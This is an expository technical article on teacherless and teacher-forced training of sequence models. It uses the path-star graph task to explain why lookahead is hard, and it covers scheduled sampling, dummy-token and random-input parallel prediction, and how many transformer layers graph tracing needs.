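# Teacherless Training for Sequence Models: Predicting Tokens Without Ground-Truth Inputs, and the Internal Computation It Requires

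## Background: teacher forcing, its alternatives and the path-star task

Teacherless training trains a language model to produce a whole answer from the question alone, with the correct answer hidden from its input. Under teacher forcing, the standard method, the model instead predicts each word of a training text from all the true words before it. The choice of method may matter a good deal when the start of an answer depends on its end, as in a detective story, where the author has to choose the culprit before planting the first clue. Producing such an answer takes lookahead, which means computing something about a later word before writing an earlier one. Researchers disagree about whether teacher forcing hinders learning to look ahead, and about how much hiding the answer helps. Much of their evidence comes from the path-star task, a small graph puzzle.

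### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns to every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Take a prompt p and a correct answer of n tokens, r₁ to rₙ. Teacher forcing adjusts the model's parameters to maximise, on average over the training examples, the sum

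log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, r₁) + … + log P(rₙ | p, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁).

Each term scores one prediction, and the model's input, shown to the right of the bar, is the prompt and the true answer up to that point. A true token adds almost nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability near 1, since log 1 = 0, and adds a large negative number if the model gave it a tiny probability. The sum does not depend on what the model would have written at the earlier positions. Pretraining on raw text uses the same formula, except that every token counts as part of the answer.

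Michael Jordan used teacher forcing in 1986 on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward, and found that it sped up learning. Williams and Zipser (1989) named it in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. In a passage reproduced in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, they describe a technique already in frequent use, in which the network continues its computation with the correct value of a unit's output, wherever that value is known, instead of the value the unit produced. The tutorial illustrates the benefit with an untrained network that generates "a" as the first word of a sentence that should begin with "Mary". If "a" became the next input, the network would be off track from the first word and penalized for every word after it. With teacher forcing,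 the mistake is still scored, but the network receives "Mary" as its next input.

Teacher forcing gained a second advantage with the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer processes all positions of a text at once, and each position gathers information from others through a mechanism called attention. A causal mask limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. The model can therefore take in the whole true text at once without any position seeing the token it has to predict. One pass produces a prediction and a training signal for every token in the sequence. To train on its own output instead, the model would first have to generate that output token by token.

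When a language model is in use, there is no true answer to give it as input, so it produces text by autoregressive generation. The model computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling procedure picks one, the token is added to the input, and the model runs again. The phrase "next-token prediction" covers both this process and teacher forcing. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that conflating the two has harmed much of the debate about whether language models can plan.

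### What the chain rule guarantees

A simple piece of probability theory seems to settle that debate in favour of next-token prediction. By the chain rule, the probability of any answer factors into next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, …, rₙ | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | p, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁).

If a predictor outputs exactly the factors on the right, sampling from it one token at a time reproduces the distribution on the left, whether over proofs, plans or novels. Generating text from left to right therefore does not by itself limit the kinds of text a model can produce.

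The rule establishes that a suitable predictor exists as a mathematical function, but it puts no limit on how hard the factors are to compute. If the prompt describes a maze and the answer is the way out, the first factor already depends on the solution of the maze. The rule also does not guarantee that training will find such a predictor. Training improves the parameters in small steps from some initial setting, and it can settle on a function that does well on most terms of the sum and badly on the one that matters.

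In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied how many examples a transformer needs to learn to write out a chain of reasoning steps and end on the right answer. Suppose the model has W parameters and L layers, the input has T tokens and the chain has T′ tokens. They proved that, at a given error tolerance, a number of examples proportional to L·W·log((T + T′)W) is enough if one picks any model that reproduces every step of every training example. They also proved that no other method of learning from such data needs substantially fewer examples in the worst case. In this sense, teacher forcing needs close to the minimum number of examples. But the proof assumes that one can find a model that fits all the steps, and Yang and colleagues state that they ignore the computational problem of finding it, which is the problem in dispute for tasks that need lookahead.

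### Errors that compound

The best-known objection to next-token prediction is that the chance of an error grows with the length of the generated text. Suppose a model picks the wrong token 1% of the time when all the earlier tokens are correct. The chance that it writes a 200-token answer without an error is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Yann LeCun has made a version of this argument against autoregressive models, and older versions exist in research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert.

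The arithmetic is sound for a task with a single correct answer, where one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. It fits ordinary prose less well, since a sentence can usually continue in many acceptable ways. It also stops at the first error, and what comes after may be worse. A model trained only on true prefixes has not been trained to continue from a flawed one. This mismatch is called exposure bias. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar feedback loop in long tasks, where a model's past mistakes in its context make further mistakes more likely. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully fix this. Letting Gemma3 12B see only its most recent turns helped considerably, but that works only for tasks in which nothing important lies further back. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) found the mismatch in a small Qwen3 model trained on a larger model's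 reasoning. The small model's next-token probabilities behaved differently on its own text than on the larger model's.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats next-token prediction as imitation learning and concludes that the growth of errors seen in practice probably comes from imperfect generalisation, due to the architecture, data or optimisation, rather than from a fundamental limit of the objective. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) considers the harder case in which no model in the class fits the data exactly. Runaway error is still avoidable in principle in that case, but efficient algorithms can remove only a limited amount of it.

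Bachmann and Nagarajan make a different reply. The 1% in the calculation is a generous assumption because it presupposes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. Such a model has in effect learned the right plan and sometimes makes mistakes carrying it out, so a program wrapped around it could check each step, go back and try again. If training never produced an accurate predictor, no such program can get a plan out of the model. Compounding error and failed learning are thus separate faults with separate remedies, and researchers designed most alternatives to teacher forcing to address compounding error.

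### Training without the true inputs

One remedy for exposure bias is to feed the model some of its own predictions during training. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) did this gradually in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. For each token, the network received the true previous token with probability ε, and otherwise one it had generated itself. They started with ε near 1, when the network's predictions were still close to random, and lowered it as training went on. The targets remained the true tokens throughout.

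On image captioning, this raised CIDEr, a standard quality score, from 89.5 to 92.1 and helped the team win a major captioning contest in 2015. A network that always trained on its own samples scored only 49.7, and flipping the coin once per caption instead of once per token was about as bad. Feeding in tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary achieved more than half of the gain, scoring 90.9. Bengio and colleagues took the remaining difference as evidence that the model's own errors matter, but a fair part of the benefit seems to come from any disturbance of the input.

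The method's objective is also improper, as Huszár (2015) showed in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*. Even with unlimited data, the model that scores best under it need not match the true distribution. This is clearest at ε = 0, where the network reads a prefix it generated, but the target is the next token of a different, real text. The generated tokens carry no information about the target beyond what the prompt gives, so the best policy is to ignore them and predict whatever tends to occur at that position. *Professor Forcing* (2016) repeats the objection but acknowledges that scheduled sampling improves results on some tasks.

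Reinforcement learning also removes the true answer as a target. The model writes complete answers, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that this update amounts to teacher forcing on the model's own answer. They doubt that it can help a model that has not learned to plan at all, since a model that gives the correct plan a probability near zero will almost never write it, leaving nothing to reinforce. In on-policy distillation, a stronger model corrects text written by the model being trained, called the student. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) describes this as an effective answer to exposure bias, but *Backtracking When It Strays* reports that the stronger model's probabilities tend to lower the probability of whatever the student wrote, which leaves the student with too little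 positive guidance.

The idea behind scheduled sampling is still in use. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026), in *Soft Teacher Forcing*, blend the true token with the model's guess instead of choosing between them. Their method runs the model once over the true text and collects its probabilities at every position. It then averages the embeddings of the vocabulary (the vectors that stand for tokens inside the model) with those probabilities as weights, which yields a "soft token" for each position of the answer. A second pass trains on the mixture

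input = α × soft token + (1 − α) × true token,

where α is a random number between 0 and 1, usually close to one end or the other. Setting α to 0 gives back ordinary teacher forcing.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Gemma2-2B reached 49.3% accuracy with this method, against 44.7% with teacher forcing and 46.4% with scheduled sampling. Six other models, of up to 9 billion parameters, also improved. Training took 42% longer. The ablations are more informative about lookahead than these gains are. With α fixed at 1, so that soft tokens completely replaced the true ones, the gain disappeared. Accuracy also fell when Fahes and colleagues computed more than a few of the soft tokens from earlier soft tokens instead of from the true text. These results show that the method works by keeping the inputs close to the true text. All the tests used math problems with worked solutions, where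 the reasoning comes before the answer and a model has less need to look ahead.

A result from last month is consistent with this. *S²LMR* (2026) picks relevant passages out of long documents one step at a time. At the context length used in training, it did about equally well whether it was trained on true or predicted earlier steps. As contexts grew longer, the version trained on predicted steps deteriorated faster.

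Corrupting part of the true input takes less compute than sampling from the model. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) masks some of the answer tokens or replaces them with random ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. Noise can also be added to the embeddings instead of the tokens. Fahes and colleagues did this as a control, and at the best setting it raised GSM8K accuracy from 44.7% to 45.6%, still well below the accuracy of their own method.

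Teacherless training replaces every answer token in the input with an uninformative dummy token, written `$`, and keeps the true tokens as targets. Giovanni Monea and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to speed up generation. Bachmann and Nagarajan used it to test whether a model learns to plan when it can no longer read the true answer in its input.

### The path-star task

The path-star task is meant to require lookahead and hardly anything else. A path-star graph has a start node with D separate paths leading away from it. Each path has M nodes, counting the start, so the graph has D(M − 1) + 1 nodes. The prompt lists the edges in random order, each with the node nearer the start written first. It also names the start and a goal, which is the last node of one path. The answer is the path from start to goal.

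Take D = 2 and M = 5, with the paths 4-9-2-6-7 and 4-1-5-3-8. The model might receive the edges in this order:

5→3, 2→6, 4→1, 6→7, 9→2, 3→8, 4→9, 1→5; start 4, goal 7.

The correct answer is 4 9 2 6 7. The first token copies the start node from the prompt. The second, 9, is the leading node and the only token that involves a choice, since 4 has two outgoing edges and every later node on the path has at most one. A model that guesses the leading node will be right half the time, or 1/D of the time in general.

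There are two ways to find the leading node without guessing. One is to search forward from the start, node 4. One path goes through 9, 2 and 6 to 7, and the other goes through 1, 5 and 3 to 8. The first path ends at the goal, so the answer begins with 9. Following every path to its end takes D(M − 1) edge lookups, eight in this case, and the model has to keep track of which leading node each path came from. The other way is to trace back from the goal. Each node after the start has exactly one incoming edge, so the trace goes from 7 to 6, 2, 9 and then 4. This recovers the path in reverse with four lookups and no choices, however many other paths the graph has. However, the trace finds 9 after 6 and 2, and the answer has to list 9 before them.

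Memorising graphs is of little use. Bachmann and Nagarajan drew node labels at random from 100 numbers and trained on 200,000 examples. With those labels, even this small shape allows about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations of labels and goal, by a formula that Frydenlund gives. Training and test graphs share the same D and M, so an unfamiliar size cannot explain a model's failure. Frydenlund uses only as many labels as the graph has nodes, generates new graphs throughout training, and puts the start and goal before the edges. The causal mask hides later tokens, so this last change makes the goal available to the model while it processes the edge list.

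The puzzle also makes it easy to see what the various training methods hide. Suppose the target is 6, the fourth token of the answer. The answer tokens in the input before it could look like this:

| Training method | Input before the target 6 |
|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 4, 9, 2 |
| Scheduled sampling, with one wrong sample | 4, 1, 2 |
| Soft Teacher Forcing | 4, a blend of 9 and 1, 2 |
| Masking of some tokens | 4, blank, 2 |
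| Teacherless training | `$`, `$`, `$` |

In every row but the last, the 2 remains in the input, so the network can find the target by following the edge 2→6. Masking sometimes hides the 2 as well, which removes the shortcut for that example. Blending doesn't remove it, because a model that has learned to follow edges predicts 2 with near certainty after 4 and 9, so the soft token for that position is almost identical to the true one. The row for scheduled sampling also illustrates Huszár's objection. One position earlier, the network reads 4 and 1, from which the graph leads to 5, but training penalizes it for not predicting 2.

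Compounding error plays little part in this task. Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a small teacher-forced transformer the correct leading node and let it generate the rest, and its accuracy hardly dropped even on paths of 40 nodes. The difficulty is in choosing the leading node, which their teacher-forced models did no better than chance.

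## How teacherless training with dummy tokens works

Teacherless training changes what the model reads but not what it has to predict. For a prompt p and an answer of n tokens, it maximises, on average over the training examples, the sum

log P(r₁ | p) + log P(r₂ | p, `$`) + log P(r₃ | p, `$`, `$`) + … + log P(rₙ | p, `$`, …, `$`),

where the last term has n − 1 dummy tokens in its input. Only the first term is the same as under teacher forcing.

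In the path-star example, the prompt ends with the goal, 7, and the answer is 4 9 2 6 7. The table gives the newest input token at each step. The model can also read the whole prompt and every input token above the newest one.

| Target | Newest input, teacher forcing | Newest input, teacherless |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 (end of the prompt) | 7 (end of the prompt) |
| 9 | 4 | `$` |
| 2 | 9 | `$` |
| 6 | 2 | `$` |
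| 7 | 6 | `$` |

The dummies all have the same embedding, but a transformer also receives each token's position, so it can tell the second dummy from the fourth. The causal mask stays in place, so the computation at the fourth dummy can use the internal states at the first three, but not the other way round. A training step takes one pass over the sequence, as in teacher forcing.

The teacherless objective penalises a failure to look ahead more than teacher forcing does. Suppose a model can list both paths of the example but cannot tell which one ends at the goal. Under teacher forcing, its loss (the negative of the sum) is log 2, or 0.693, for the 9 and zero for the later tokens, because the true 9 in the input identifies the path. Under the teacherless objective, its loss is 0.693 on each of 9, 2 and 6, about 2.08 in total. The loss is zero on the start and the goal, which the model can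 copy from the prompt.

At inference, the trained model receives the prompt followed by n − 1 dummies and outputs probabilities for all n answer positions in a single forward pass. Its output is never fed back in, and doing so would be a mistake because those positions held only dummies during training. The number of dummies must be fixed in advance, which is easy on the path-star task because every answer has M tokens.

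### From faster generation to forced lookahead

Monea, Joulin and Grave (2023) devised these inputs in *PaSS* to speed up an existing language model. When a large model writes text, moving its parameters out of memory takes most of the time, so a pass over five tokens takes nearly as long as a pass over one. Speculative sampling takes advantage of this by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. Their method, parallel speculative sampling, removes the need for the small model by appending L "look-ahead" tokens to the text and having the large model write the draft itself.

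Each round takes two passes through the model. The first produces an ordinary next token and, at the look-ahead positions, guesses for the L tokens after it. The second takes the guesses as input and computes the probability q that the model would normally give each of them. If the first pass gave a guess probability d, the procedure accepts it with probability min(1, q/d). At the first rejection, it samples a replacement, weighted towards tokens that the first pass made too unlikely, and discards the remaining guesses. This rule leaves the distribution of the generated text unchanged. If every guess is accepted, the two passes produce L + 2 tokens, so four look-ahead tokens could at best triple the speed.

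Monea and colleagues froze a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and trained only the embeddings of the look-ahead tokens. With four look-ahead tokens, the time to generate 512 tokens of code fell from 12.7 to 9.0 seconds when sampling strongly favored likely tokens, and from 12.5 to 9.8 seconds when sampling was more varied. The 9.0-second result implies that about one guess in five was accepted. Using an untrained placeholder in the same positions saved very little time, and generation was slower with eight look-ahead tokens than with six.

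*Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) also uses dummy inputs, in models that run the same block of layers several times for each token. The model drafts a block of tokens by running the layers once over copies of a learned mask vector, then checks the draft with the full number of runs. This made generation up to 7.5 times faster without changing the output. The training loss gives the most weight to the earliest guesses, because a guess is useful only if all the guesses before it pass the check.

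In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan used these dummy inputs for a different purpose. They trained the model itself instead of a few embeddings, replaced the whole answer in the input with dummies, and dropped the check, using the model's guesses as the answer. On some of the easier graphs, a model trained this way found the leading node where a teacher-forced one could not, so the true tokens in the input had been part of the problem. Without the check, nothing corrects guesses that do not fit together.

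### What the objective cannot represent

Every example has the same dummies, so the input for the target rᵢ contains no more information than the prompt. The best possible prediction at that position is therefore P(rᵢ | p), the probability of the token averaged over everything that might come before it. The average loss of this prediction is the entropy H(Rᵢ | p), a measure of how uncertain the i-th token is when only the prompt is known. The best total under teacher forcing is H(R₁, …, Rₙ | p), the uncertainty of the answer as a whole. The best teacherless loss is higher by

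C = H(R₁ | p) + … + H(Rₙ | p) − H(R₁, …, Rₙ | p).

This difference is the total correlation of the answer tokens given the prompt. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the tokens are independent given the prompt. *Beam Search for Error-Correcting Codes via Conditional Diffusion* (2026) credits Watanabe (1960) with introducing the concept.

Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, "A B" and "C D". A teacher-forced model has to guess the first token, but then reads it and knows the second. A teacherless model has to guess both. The best achievable losses, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), are:

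| | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Teacherless training | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |

The total correlation is 0.693 nats, or one bit. Sampling from the best teacherless model yields "A B", "A D", "C B" and "C D" a quarter of the time each, so half of its answers are the invalid mixtures "A D" and "C B". *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example with "New York" and "Los Angeles", where the mixtures are "New Angeles" and "Los York".

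A larger network would not help, because the model's prediction for each position in the example is already exactly right. As *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out, improving the separate predictions cannot remove an error that comes from multiplying them together. The second position can read the internal state at the first, but this does not help either, because that state is a fixed function of the prompt. It can represent that A and C are equally likely, but not which of them the sampler will pick.

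Taking the most probable token at each position, instead of sampling, can also go wrong. Suppose the correct output is "A B" with probability 0.4, "C D" with probability 0.3, and "E D" with probability 0.3. The most probable first token is A, with 0.4, and the most probable second token is D, with 0.6, so the result is "A D", which is never correct.

For ordinary text the gap is large. Asadov and colleagues estimated it for masked diffusion language models, which fill in several blanks per pass and so have the same difficulty. For blocks of four adjacent tokens with all later text hidden, the total correlation averaged 4.9 to 5.5 bits on three of the four models. At 5 bits, the true joint distribution gives a typical continuation about 32 times the probability that independent predictions give it. When the model could also see the text after the block, the average fell to about 1.7 bits.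 The fourth model gave lower figures, but its predictions on prose were too inconsistent with one another for the estimate to mean much.

The gap is zero on the path-star task because each prompt has exactly one correct answer. The entropy of every answer token given the prompt is therefore zero, and a perfect teacherless model gives probability 1 to 4, 9, 2, 6 and 7 in turn. If a teacherless model fails on this task, either it cannot compute the answer or training did not find a solution. A model that has not solved the puzzle can still produce mixtures, such as 4 9 5 6 7, which jumps from one path to the other and back.

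A detective story is a much less favourable case, because the prompt leaves the culprit open and the clues have to fit whichever culprit the author chooses. A model trained on many such stories with dummy inputs would learn how often each clue and each culprit occurs, and would combine clues that point to the butler with a confession by the gardener. The plain objective therefore suits problems whose answer the prompt determines. It is poorly suited to open-ended writing, although such writing is one of the main reasons for wanting lookahead. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related result for text predicted in blocks. There, the gap equals the dependence between the blocks given the prompt, so it is determined by the data and the choice of blocks, not by the model's parameters.

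### Random inputs that coordinate the positions

One fix is to replace the dummies with random numbers. Ordinary sampling already uses a random number for each token it generates. The sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each possible token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. It then draws a random number u from that range and picks the token whose interval contains u. In the two-answer example, A could occupy the interval from 0 to 0.5 and C the rest, so u = 0.3 selects A and u = 0.8 selects C. Normally the sampler draws u after the model has computed the probabilities. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (Draxler, Will and colleagues, 2025) instead draws all the numbers beforehand and gives them to the model as input. If the first number is 0.3, the model can compute at the second position that the first token will be A, and output B there.

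They prove that this is enough to represent any dependence between tokens. Let P be any next-token distribution, t₁ to tᵢ₋₁ the text so far, and uᵢ, uᵢ₊₁, … independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Then for every later position k there is a function f with

tₖ = f(t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; uᵢ, …, uₖ),

and the tokens it yields have exactly the distribution that sampling one at a time from P would give. The proof is by induction. The text so far determines the probabilities for position i, and uᵢ picks the token. That token determines the probabilities for the next position, where uᵢ₊₁ picks again, and so on. A second theorem covers a version that withholds uₖ from the prediction of tₖ. Its correct output is the full distribution P(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁), so the best loss in the two-answer example drops back to 0.693.

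Like the chain rule, the theorem guarantees that a function exists, but that function may be hard for a network to compute. To predict the tenth new token, the model has to work out the previous nine, at least implicitly, in a single pass.

Draxler and colleagues tested the effect on code with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. At a point where the program could continue with either an import or a function definition, independent prediction produced incompatible combinations such as "def numpy" about 60% of the time. With random inputs, this happened less than 1% of the time. When a second model checked the drafts, it accepted 7.0 tokens per step with random inputs and 6.2 with a generic mask token. The difference is modest, perhaps because earlier code often leaves little choice about what comes next. With checking, a 7-billion-parameter chat model became 2.4 times faster.

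Training requires random numbers that match a known text. An existing autoregressive model supplies the probabilities, and each u can be any number within the true token's stretch. For the answer "C D", the first number can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The inputs can therefore carry information about the true answer, which matters if the purpose is to force lookahead. Where the existing model is certain of a token, the stretch covers the whole range and u is as uninformative as a dummy. But a teacher-forced model that has not solved the path-star task gives 9 and 1 equal probability, so u shows which of them is correct, and the later positions could in principle go back to following edges.

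### A variational version

Without an existing model to supply the probabilities, this kind of training has to find the random numbers one token at a time, which is slow. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, Draxler, Geyer and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder reads the true text and proposes random inputs that should produce it, and the decoder reconstructs the text from those inputs in parallel. The two share nearly all their parameters.

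The probability of a text x under the decoder is an average over all possible random inputs, almost none of which produce x, so computing it directly is hopeless. A variational bound avoids the average by using only the inputs that the encoder proposes. For a text of L tokens, with q for the encoder's probabilities,

−log P(x) ≤ average of [−log P(x₁ | u₁) − … − log P(x_L | u₁, …, u_L)] − log q(x₁) − … − log q(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁).

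The bracketed part is the decoder's loss for reconstructing the text. The remaining terms are a penalty for choosing the random inputs to suit the text instead of drawing them independently of it, and this penalty equals the ordinary teacher-forcing loss. In the two-answer example, a perfect decoder has zero loss on both tokens and the encoder's loss is 0.693 on the first, so the total is again 0.693.

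Models of up to 3 billion parameters trained this way came close to the loss of ordinary models. After fine-tuning, versions with 1.3 billion parameters did about as well as an autoregressive counterpart on math and coding tests and slightly worse on following instructions, and they answered 2.3 to 5.7 times faster. The decoder worked in blocks of 16 tokens rather than producing whole answers in one pass, because reconstruction became harder with length, and each block still needed checking. Under an exact check, even the 3-billion-parameter model gained only 2.26 tokens per pass. Teacher forcing also makes up half of the objective, so the input for that half contains the true tokens.

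### Feedback from a teacher model

Another remedy is to settle for one coherent answer instead of the full range of answers. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two training sentences, one about a zookeeper feeding bamboo to a panda and the other about a zookeeper feeding meat to a lion. A model that predicts the last two words independently will pair the panda with meat a quarter of the time. Comparing its output with the true text does not fix this, because the true text is sometimes about the panda and sometimes about the lion.

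In this method, the student model receives some text followed by mask tokens and outputs its most probable token at every position. A teacher model, which is a frozen copy of the original next-token predictor, then receives the student's output. At each position, the teacher predicts a token from the student's preceding tokens, and training moves the student towards that prediction. If the student outputs "panda meat", the teacher predicts "bamboo" after "panda". This correction depends on the student's first word, so it trains the student to output words that fit together.

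A model that predicts tokens independently can still represent a single coherent answer by giving each of its tokens a probability of 1. *Alpha Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a loss that scores tokens separately leads to "I is", while a loss on the whole sequence leads to "I am", although both models predict their tokens independently. This certainty removes variety from the output, and the loss that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use reaches its minimum only when the student gives one token at each position a probability of 1.

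The student was trained on math problems with blocks of 2 to 16 tokens. At inference, it kept the tokens of a block up to the first one with a probability below 90%, with no second model to check them. On GSM8K, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became more than three times faster and lost less than 3% in accuracy, while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 7% at a similar speed. Results were worse when the targets were the true next tokens instead of the teacher's choices, even on text the teacher had written. The feedback on the student's own choices therefore accounts for at least part of the gain.

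This feedback can make the tokens consistent, but it cannot supply lookahead that the teacher lacks. On the path-star task, a teacher that chooses the leading node at random is as likely to choose 1 as 9. If the student writes 4 1 5 3 8, each step after the 1 follows an edge of the graph, so the teacher will not correct anything before the last token, and it may not correct that one either.

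## What must be computed before the first answer token

In the running example, whose answer is 4 9 2 6 7, the first token that requires computation is the leading node, 9. A model that traces back from the goal can stop after three lookups: 7 to 6, 6 to 2 and 2 to 9. It does not need a fourth lookup, from 9 to the start, 4, because every path has five nodes. On paths of M nodes, the trace takes M − 2 lookups.

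The model cannot skip any of these links. If the edges 2→6 and 5→3 swapped endpoints to become 2→3 and 5→6, the paths would be 4-9-2-3-8 and 4-1-5-6-7, and the correct leading node for goal 7 would be 1. Swapping the endpoints of 9→2 and 1→5, or of 6→7 and 3→8, would have the same effect.

The causal mask prevents the position that predicts 9 from attending to the later positions that predict 2 and 6, so all three lookups must happen at or before the position that predicts 9.

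This is true under both training methods. When a teacher-forced model predicts 9, its newest input is the true token 4, which the prompt already contains, so it adds no more information than a dummy would. The methods differ only in what they demand for the tokens after 9:

| Target | Lookups with true tokens in the input | Lookups with dummies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | none (copy the start) | none (copy the start) |
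| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | none (copy the goal) | none (copy the goal) |

With true tokens in the input, the model can find 2 with one lookup from the revealed 9. With dummy tokens, it needs the first lookup of the trace to find 6, the first two to find 2, and all three to find 9. Later tokens therefore need fewer lookups, which fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's observation that their teacherless models learned the later tokens first.

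### Whether the model has to store the whole answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan go further and argue by induction that a successful teacherless model must have computed and stored the whole path by the time it outputs the first node. To predict a node, the model needs the node that follows it, because it traces the path backward from the goal. That next node is not in the input, so the model must have computed it and stored it in an internal state. The same reasoning applies to each later node, up to the goal. They describe this mechanism as hypothetical.

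A model that traces back one node at a time must compute both 6 and 2, but it doesn't have to store both at once. Once the trace has reached 2, the model no longer needs the 6 and can overwrite it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives a program that works this way. It keeps the current node in a single slot, which would hold 7, then 6, then 2, then 9.

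A forward search also doesn't require any position to store the full path 9, 2, 6, 7. The model could carry the label "9" outward along one path and the label "1" along the other. At the ends of the paths, node 7 would have the label 9 and node 8 the label 1, so the label on the goal is the leading node.

A teacherless model outputs all its answer tokens in one pass, so the complete path exists by the time the model outputs any of it. But the path can be spread over the positions that predict it. The 6, for example, can be computed at its own position by a single lookup. At the position that predicts 9, the model needs only the result of the trace, so not finding 2 and 6 in the internal state there would not prove that the model had guessed.

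### Counting layers

A transformer's depth limits how many lookups it can make one after another. Attention in each layer reads the states the previous layer produced, so a lookup that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer.

The edge 6→7 takes up two tokens, so the model has to use the first layer to copy the 6 onto the position of the 7 before it can use the pair as a unit. In the same layer, the position that predicts 9 can copy the goal from the prompt. The second layer then traces from 7 to 6, the third from 6 to 2, and the fourth from 2 to 9. At this rate, a path of M nodes needs M − 1 layers.

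Pointer doubling is faster. Every node starts with a pointer to the node before it. In each round, all nodes at once replace their pointer with the pointer of the node they point to. Nodes next to the start point to themselves, so that the trace ends there. On the correct path of the example, the pointers change like this:

| Node | At first | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
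| 6 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

After the second round, the goal points directly to the leading node. Each round doubles the distance that a pointer can span, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the path length. Frydenlund counts log₂(M − 1) rounds, rounded up. The saving is small on short paths and large on long ones:

| | M = 5 | M = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups in the trace | 3 | 15 |
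| Layers at one lookup per layer | 4 | 16 |
| Rounds of doubling | 2 | 4 |
| Layers with doubling | 3 | 5 |

These counts assume that one layer can join the two ends of each edge, that each lookup or round takes one more layer, and that every position can read the positions it needs. They apply to two particular methods and are not lower limits for graphs this small. They don't depend on the number of paths, D, because the nodes on extra paths are processed in parallel and add no steps.

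Lack of depth cannot explain why teacher forcing fails on the smallest graphs. Paths of five nodes need only four layers, and Bachmann and Nagarajan used transformers with 12 and 36. On longer paths, limited depth can confound the results. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tested paths of 20 nodes, which take 19 layers at one lookup per layer, so their 12-layer transformer would have needed a faster method, such as the logarithmic one. In his 2025 experiments, Frydenlund used eight layers on paths of up to 15 nodes, and he notes that it is unclear whether the logarithmic method is harder to learn than the linear one. A shallow model may therefore fail on long paths only because it did not learn the faster method.

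### Proofs that transformers can express the task

Frydenlund proved that transformers can solve the path-star task. The proof uses programs he wrote in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. If a RASP program solves a task, some setting of a transformer's parameters solves it too. The proof does not show that training would find that setting.

Three of his programs trace the paths one edge at a time, in networks without a causal mask. One works backward from the goal, another works backward from the end of every path, and the third works forward from every leading node. Each repeats its step M − 2 times, using one or more layers each time. A fourth program uses doubling and needs extra positions to store its intermediate results. The number of extra positions grows with M, and the markers that separate edges in the prompt can be used for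 this storage. The program keeps the original one-step links alongside the longer ones because the last jump may need to be short.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) provides more general evidence from a task called k-hop. A single hop starts at the last token of a sequence, finds that token's most recent earlier occurrence, and moves to the token that followed it. In the sequence "baebcabebdea", the last token is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the first hop leads to that "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so the second hop leads to that "c". Each hop starts where the previous one ended, like the trace in the path-star task.

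They proved that a causal transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can compute k hops. It needs only one attention head per layer, and its width does not have to grow with sequence length. For the traces in the table above, which have 3 and 15 lookups, the formula gives 3 and 5 layers, the same as the counts for doubling.

Sanford and colleagues also gave evidence that transformers cannot do much better. They showed that a group of computers with limited memory can simulate a transformer in a number of communication rounds proportional to its number of layers. According to a well-known conjecture, such computers need a number of rounds proportional to log N to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. If the conjecture holds, transformers of moderate width need a number of layers proportional to log k to follow a long chain of k hops.

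The experiments used transformers with two to six layers, trained on sequences of 100 tokens with the number of hops, k, ranging from 0 to 16. The four-layer network did well up to 4 hops, the five-layer network up to 8 and the six-layer network up to 16, as the formula predicts. The networks' attention patterns corresponded to the intermediate hops. Training can therefore find a doubling method at least sometimes, though the training data mixed all hop counts, so the networks always had easy versions to learn from.

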